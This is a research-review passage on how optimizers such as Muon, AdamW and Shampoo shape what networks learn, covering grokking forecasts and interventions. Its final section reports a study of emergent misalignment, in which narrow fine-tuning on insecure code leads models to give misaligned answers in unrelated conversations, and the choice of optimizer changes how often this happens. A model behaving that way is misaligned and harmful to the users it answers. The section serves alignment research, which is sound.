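Like Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, the large models GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 were pretrained with Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as the largest run in the study of the fine-tuning reversal, so the study cannot show whether AdamW would have been better at that scale.

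*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon and with SOAP, which applies Adam's rescaling along directions estimated from past gradients. The models had up to 72 billion weights and trained on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW, especially with very large batches. These results support using Muon for efficient pretraining, but as with Magma's blocked updates, a lower loss can come from learning better rules, storing more facts or both.

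Standard benchmarks provide little evidence when the models are small. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) compares optimizers on a model with 600 million weights, using six tests of commonsense reasoning. The best average score was 35.06%, while random guessing would give about 33%.

No published study appears to compare separately tuned optimizers in a large language model on multi-step questions whose answers the model could not have memorized. Researchers could add invented facts to the pretraining text, as they have with small transformers, and leave out some combinations of those facts. Testing each model on the single facts and the missing combinations would show whether an optimizer that helps the model store more facts also makes it better or worse at combining them.

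## Can the outcome be predicted and steered?

A prediction of when a network will generalize can assume that it eventually will. Predicting which solution it will reach is a different problem, because the network may still rely on a lookup table when training stops. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues could track the Fourier circuit as it grew, but they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

### Forecasting the delay

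Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned the delay law into a forecast. They assume that accuracy jumps when the squared weight norm first falls to a threshold $V_\star$, which gives a delay of

$$n = \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

$V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm when training accuracy reaches 99%. The factor κ accounts for AdamW's gradient steps, which make the weights shrink more slowly than they would under decay alone.

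The constants κ ≈ 0.25 and $V_\star$ ≈ 2,500 were measured in one setting, a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, and then kept fixed. The delay for a new run can be predicted as soon as the network has memorized the training data, using only the learning rate η, the weight decay λ and $V_{\text{mem}}$. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and $V_{\text{mem}}$ = 11,900, the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

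| New runs | Number of runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Other learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus a perceptron | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

The error in the first row is about as large as the differences between repeated runs with the same settings, so a forecast of this kind can hardly be more accurate. Forecasts were less accurate for the 12 runs with other moduli, which the last row combines with the runs from the rows above. The averages imply an error of about 38% for these 12 runs alone, and the error at modulus 53 was 67%. The factor κ varied from about 0.18 in one two-layer transformer to 0.37 in another, so a forecaster has to measure it again for each architecture.

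Much of the accuracy comes from the learning rate and the weight decay, which the experimenter chooses. In separate fits, these explained 98% and 99% of the variation, while the ratio of the norms explained only 8%. The errors also don't indicate whether a network will grok, because a run that never groks has no delay to compare with the forecast.

Truong and colleagues tested the mechanism by intervening at the moment of memorization. They froze the weight norm in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of these six runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. In the six altered runs, the weights turned only 10–13 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with about 47 degrees by the time the ordinary runs grokked. The change in direction matters because shrinking every weight by the same factor hardly changes the network's answers.

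The six failures do not prove that the norm has to fall. In the earlier experiments with a fixed norm, perceptrons still grokked, but the wait roughly doubled with every 10% increase in the norm. The frozen norm here was about twice the threshold, so the wait may have been far longer than the runs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model that generalizes late even without weight decay, and derives the length of the plateau. The first-passage formula instead gives an infinite delay when there is no weight decay.

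### The same run can end differently

A forecast that works on average can still fail for a single run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained 300 small transformers, each with 11,856 weights, on addition modulo 10. Each network was trained twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. A run counted as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%. Both runs in a pair had the same starting weights, data and batch order. They differed only in the order in which the computer added numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.

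In 49 of the 300 pairs, only one network grokked. The totals were similar, with 74 networks grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the totals were again almost equal, at 86 and 85.

If the seed had no influence, about 115 of the 300 pairs would have differed in the first comparison and about 25 of the 100 in the second. Given the actual counts, knowing the seed helped predict the outcome in the first comparison but helped little in the second.

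The share of networks that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. But the 70% criterion is lenient. Training in this experiment covered 80 of the 100 possible pairs, so a lookup table that ignored the order of the two inputs would be correct on about 75% of the held-out pairs. With an 80% threshold, the shares were 20%, 17%, 70% and zero.

Another of Ootani's experiments shows why accuracy on unseen inputs can mislead. The task was (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, with 160 training examples. A single network never grokked it. A pair of networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, succeeded in all ten runs at a decay of 0.1, because 80 examples cover most of each small table. In one pair, though, the addition network was right on 97% of the sums in its training set and 10% of the others. It had memorized most of the addition table, which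 the pair's accuracy on the combined task did not reveal.

### Short pulses of weight decay

An intervention may work at one stage of training and not at another. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained 70 networks across three tasks and saved each network's full state at many points between memorization and generalization. They trained ten copies from each saved state, 239,260 in total. In each of the ten, they raised or lowered the weight decay by a different amount for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded when the copy generalized.

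In one task, the network had to tell whether two numbers had the same parity. A typical network fitted the training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Brief changes in weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalization in no consistent direction. From about epoch 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay made the network generalize sooner and weaker decay made it generalize later, with larger changes having larger effects.

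Lin and Wang also compared the weights of each copy with those of the undisturbed network, taken when each first reached 95%. They measured how much the test loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. It often rose sharply if the pulse had come early, but hardly at all if it had come late. They conclude that early pulses can redirect a network to another solution, while late ones mainly change how fast it learns.

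"Another solution" here means a different set of weights. A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, for instance if their neurons are in a different order. The early pulses may have acted as random nudges, much like the rounding in Ootani's networks. Because both networks in each comparison had already generalized, the barriers are not evidence about whether a network learns a lookup table or the general solution. Ali's windows of decay on the anchor task come closer to such evidence, since accuracy on unseen pairs depended on when the decay was applied.

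An experimenter cannot use the pulses to predict the outcome early either. The ordered response begins long before accuracy rises, but detecting it requires training the copies until they generalize.

The even-or-odd task is also a difficult case for the first-passage formula. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization throughout the plateau, because the gradient offset the decay. Of 1,000 networks, only 177 generalized and only 105 had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough rise. Lin and Wang analyzed 30 of these. They also analyzed all 16 networks trained on modular addition and found the late ordering there too.

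### Controlling the geometry of the features

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, steered training by controlling how many directions a network's hidden features use. After the network has had time to memorize, training adds a penalty equal to the total variance of the features outside their $d$ strongest directions. For example, if the variances are 4, 3, 0.2 and 0.1 and $d$ is 2, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

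The table shows the average number of steps to grok with the best settings found for each task. Failed runs are counted as taking the full training budget.

| Network | Task | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Addition modulo 97 | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Perceptron | Division modulo 97 | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Perceptron | Rearrangements of five objects | 300,200 | 12,800 |
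| Transformer | Addition modulo 97 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer | Division modulo 97 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer | Rearrangements of five objects | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The penalty's effect on transformers depended on their width. On addition, it sped up generalization in a transformer 32 units wide, but the same penalty could prevent generalization in wider ones. All five runs without the penalty grokked at both 64 and 128 units, while only two runs with it grokked at 64 units and one at 128.

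It is also unclear whether the number of directions is what matters. Halving all the features would cut the penalty in the example from 0.3 to 0.075 without removing any directions. Layer normalization limits this shrinking, but it usually includes an adjustable scale that allows some. Perceptrons grokked about equally fast with $d$ from 16 to 64, which suggests the exact number is not critical.

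The geometry is a weak predictor of grokking. In ordinary perceptrons, the effective number of directions in the last hidden layer fell to half its starting value after about 19,000 steps, and grokking followed some 264,000 steps later. The fall always came before grokking, but it gave little indication of how long before.

### Supplying the structure in advance

Unlike Kazanskii's penalty, Howe's extra loss term contains information about the task, because it pulls together the features of examples with the same sum. The term also raised the weight norm two- to threefold, so Howe trained 15 networks without the term and forced their norm to follow the same path. None of them generalized, whereas most of the networks with the term did, despite the high norm.

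At the strongest setting, the best run grokked 2.75 times as fast as ordinary training from the same start, but two of the ten runs did not grok within 50,000 epochs. When Howe held the norm at 45, all ten grokked, with a median speed-up of 8.6-fold. Those runs kept the extra term, so the speed-up can't be attributed to the low norm alone. Howe also tried a controller that weakened the term whenever the norm rose. After Howe tightened its settings, all ten networks grokked, with a 2.8-fold speed-up.

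The structure can be inexact, as the runs with pairs grouped by difference showed, but it has to suit the features of the general solution. When Howe grouped the pairs by size, a grouping that Fourier features cannot express, only one of 15 networks generalized. Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work* (2026), reports that grouping by invariances of the task, without using the answers, was enough to speed up grokking.

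Howe's measurements come close to predicting which solution a network will learn. Every network that put more than 80% of its embedding's power into eight frequencies generalized. All 51 networks that generalized had earlier passed at least one of two lower thresholds, one for the embedding and one for the grouping of the features. But at least one network passed the lower embedding threshold and was still at 28% accuracy when its run ended. To use any of these signals, an experimenter must already know that the general solution uses Fourier features. An experimenter can use Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size to predict which solution weight decay will favour without looking inside the network, but must measure that size for each task.

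### Letting an agent search

Researchers can let an AI agent look for an intervention instead of choosing one by hand. *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking* (Liu, June 2026) describes an agent that records more than 100 properties of the weights, gradients and features during training, picks out the most relevant ones, and then proposes and tests changes to the training method. The agent found 108 changes that made grokking start earlier.

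Liu's announcement gives no success rates across seeds. These rates matter because a search through many ideas will turn up some that worked by luck, and Ootani's results show that luck can greatly affect the outcome. Ootani's first runs suggested that graphics chips suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared in the paired comparison.

In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the optimizer's code during a single training run. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, watches for loss spikes, stalls and overfitting, and can give each group of weights its own update rule. Starting from a published recipe for a small Amharic language model, it lowered the error on new text from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence. Tuning the learning rate of the fixed recipe gave 80.89, slightly better than the agent. When the agent started from the tuned recipe, it reached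 80.73. The agent also improved an image generator's standard quality score from 2.18 to 1.83, where lower is better.

Liu judged the tricks by speed, and Bai and colleagues judged their optimizer by loss, steps and output quality. These measures don't show whether an agent can make a network learn one solution rather than another. An agent could instead aim for accuracy on combinations left out of training, but the experimenter would then need a second set that the agent never sees, because the agent could tune the optimizer to the first.

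### Designing an optimizer for a kind of solution

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimizers to favour the kinds of solution they want, even if this makes training somewhat slower. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. Researchers already design architectures to favour certain kinds of solution. When they fine-tune an existing model, the architecture is fixed, but they can still change the optimizer.

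One of their examples is meant to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's gradient by $|\theta|^\beta$, where θ is the weight. With β = 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so training mostly changes the weights that are already large. An older method gets the same effect by writing each weight as $\theta = \phi|\phi|$ and training φ. A small gradient step in φ then changes θ 4|θ| times as much as a step taken directly on θ would.

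Their other example is an experiment with Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales the rows and columns of the gradient together. A small network learned three versions of the handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. With Shampoo, the network forgot the earlier versions less than with SGD or AdamW, and its features occupied fewer directions.

Pascanu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that changing the network's parameters can achieve whatever changing the optimizer can. They accept this, but reply that some preferences may be easier to express in the optimizer. The second is that researchers should let the data decide instead of choosing preferences by hand. They reply that every optimizer already favors some solutions over others, so it is better to understand those preferences. This is a good reason to study optimizers, but it does not show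 that anyone can yet design one to produce a chosen outcome.

Researchers must first be able to specify and measure the property they want, as they can with sparsity and forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues also want networks to learn the algorithm for adding any two numbers instead of shortcuts that work only for a limited range. They suggest that algorithms need localized features and sparse access to them, but they do not test an optimizer for this goal. Sparsity would be a poor measure of whether a network has learned an algorithm, at least for modular addition, where Sager and colleagues found the same Fourier algorithm in small and large circuits.

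The second difficulty is that an optimizer's preference depends on the data and the network. Without averaging over time, and with $G = P\Sigma Q^\top$ as before, Shampoo's step is

$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = PQ^\top$$

which is also Muon's step for the same gradient. Shampoo led to features with fewer directions in the digit experiment. In the routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues, the orthogonalized update spread the solution over more directions than SGD did. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* reports that Muon also gave higher-rank weights and features than Adam in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. The tasks differ, and practical Shampoo averages over many gradients, so these results do not contradict each other. They do mean that a designer cannot assume that an update rule will have the same effect on a new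 task.

In the shape classifiers, Muon's solutions were also more sharply curved than Adam's, yet more accurate. An optimizer designed to find flat solutions, on the theory that they generalize better, might have avoided Muon's solutions.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching to Muon for fine-tuning hurts a model pretrained with Adam, apparently because it disrupts what the model already knows. The harm grew with the strength of the updates. It was smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. A developer who changes the optimizer during fine-tuning to favour a different solution may therefore lose some of what the model learned in pretraining.

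### An application to alignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, reported in 2026 that the choice of optimizer strongly affects it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes with LoRA, using four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes.

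The rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold across optimizers. Muon preserved alignment best, and Lion, which updates weights by the sign of an average gradient, did worst. SGD is hard to rank because its models gave fewer misaligned answers but also learned the training task much less well. The optimizers still differed when the researchers compared models with the same training loss, so speed of learning cannot fully explain the gap. Model size made little difference above a billion weights.

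Jason's explanation is that Adam and Lion concentrate the change to the model in a few directions, while Muon spreads it out. The researchers tested this by trying to steer the outcome with a penalty that pushed the change to spread more evenly. With Adam and Lion, misalignment on questions outside the training data fell substantially, while training loss barely rose. With Adam, misalignment disappeared in models trained on insecure code.

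The result also shows why no optimizer is best for every purpose. Orthogonalized updates have a weaker bias toward simple solutions. This hurt in the routing task, where the simple solution was the wanted one and training with these updates did not find it. The same weaker bias may help with emergent misalignment, where the broad bad behaviour appears to be the simple solution and the developer wants the model to learn the narrow task without it.

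The explanation is incomplete. Lion remained much more misaligned than Muon even with the penalty. SGD concentrated the change the most, yet the penalty made its models worse. The experiments mostly used the optimizers' default configurations and trained models only on fixed example answers. Jason lists reinforcement learning, where emergent misalignment also occurs, among the cases still to test.
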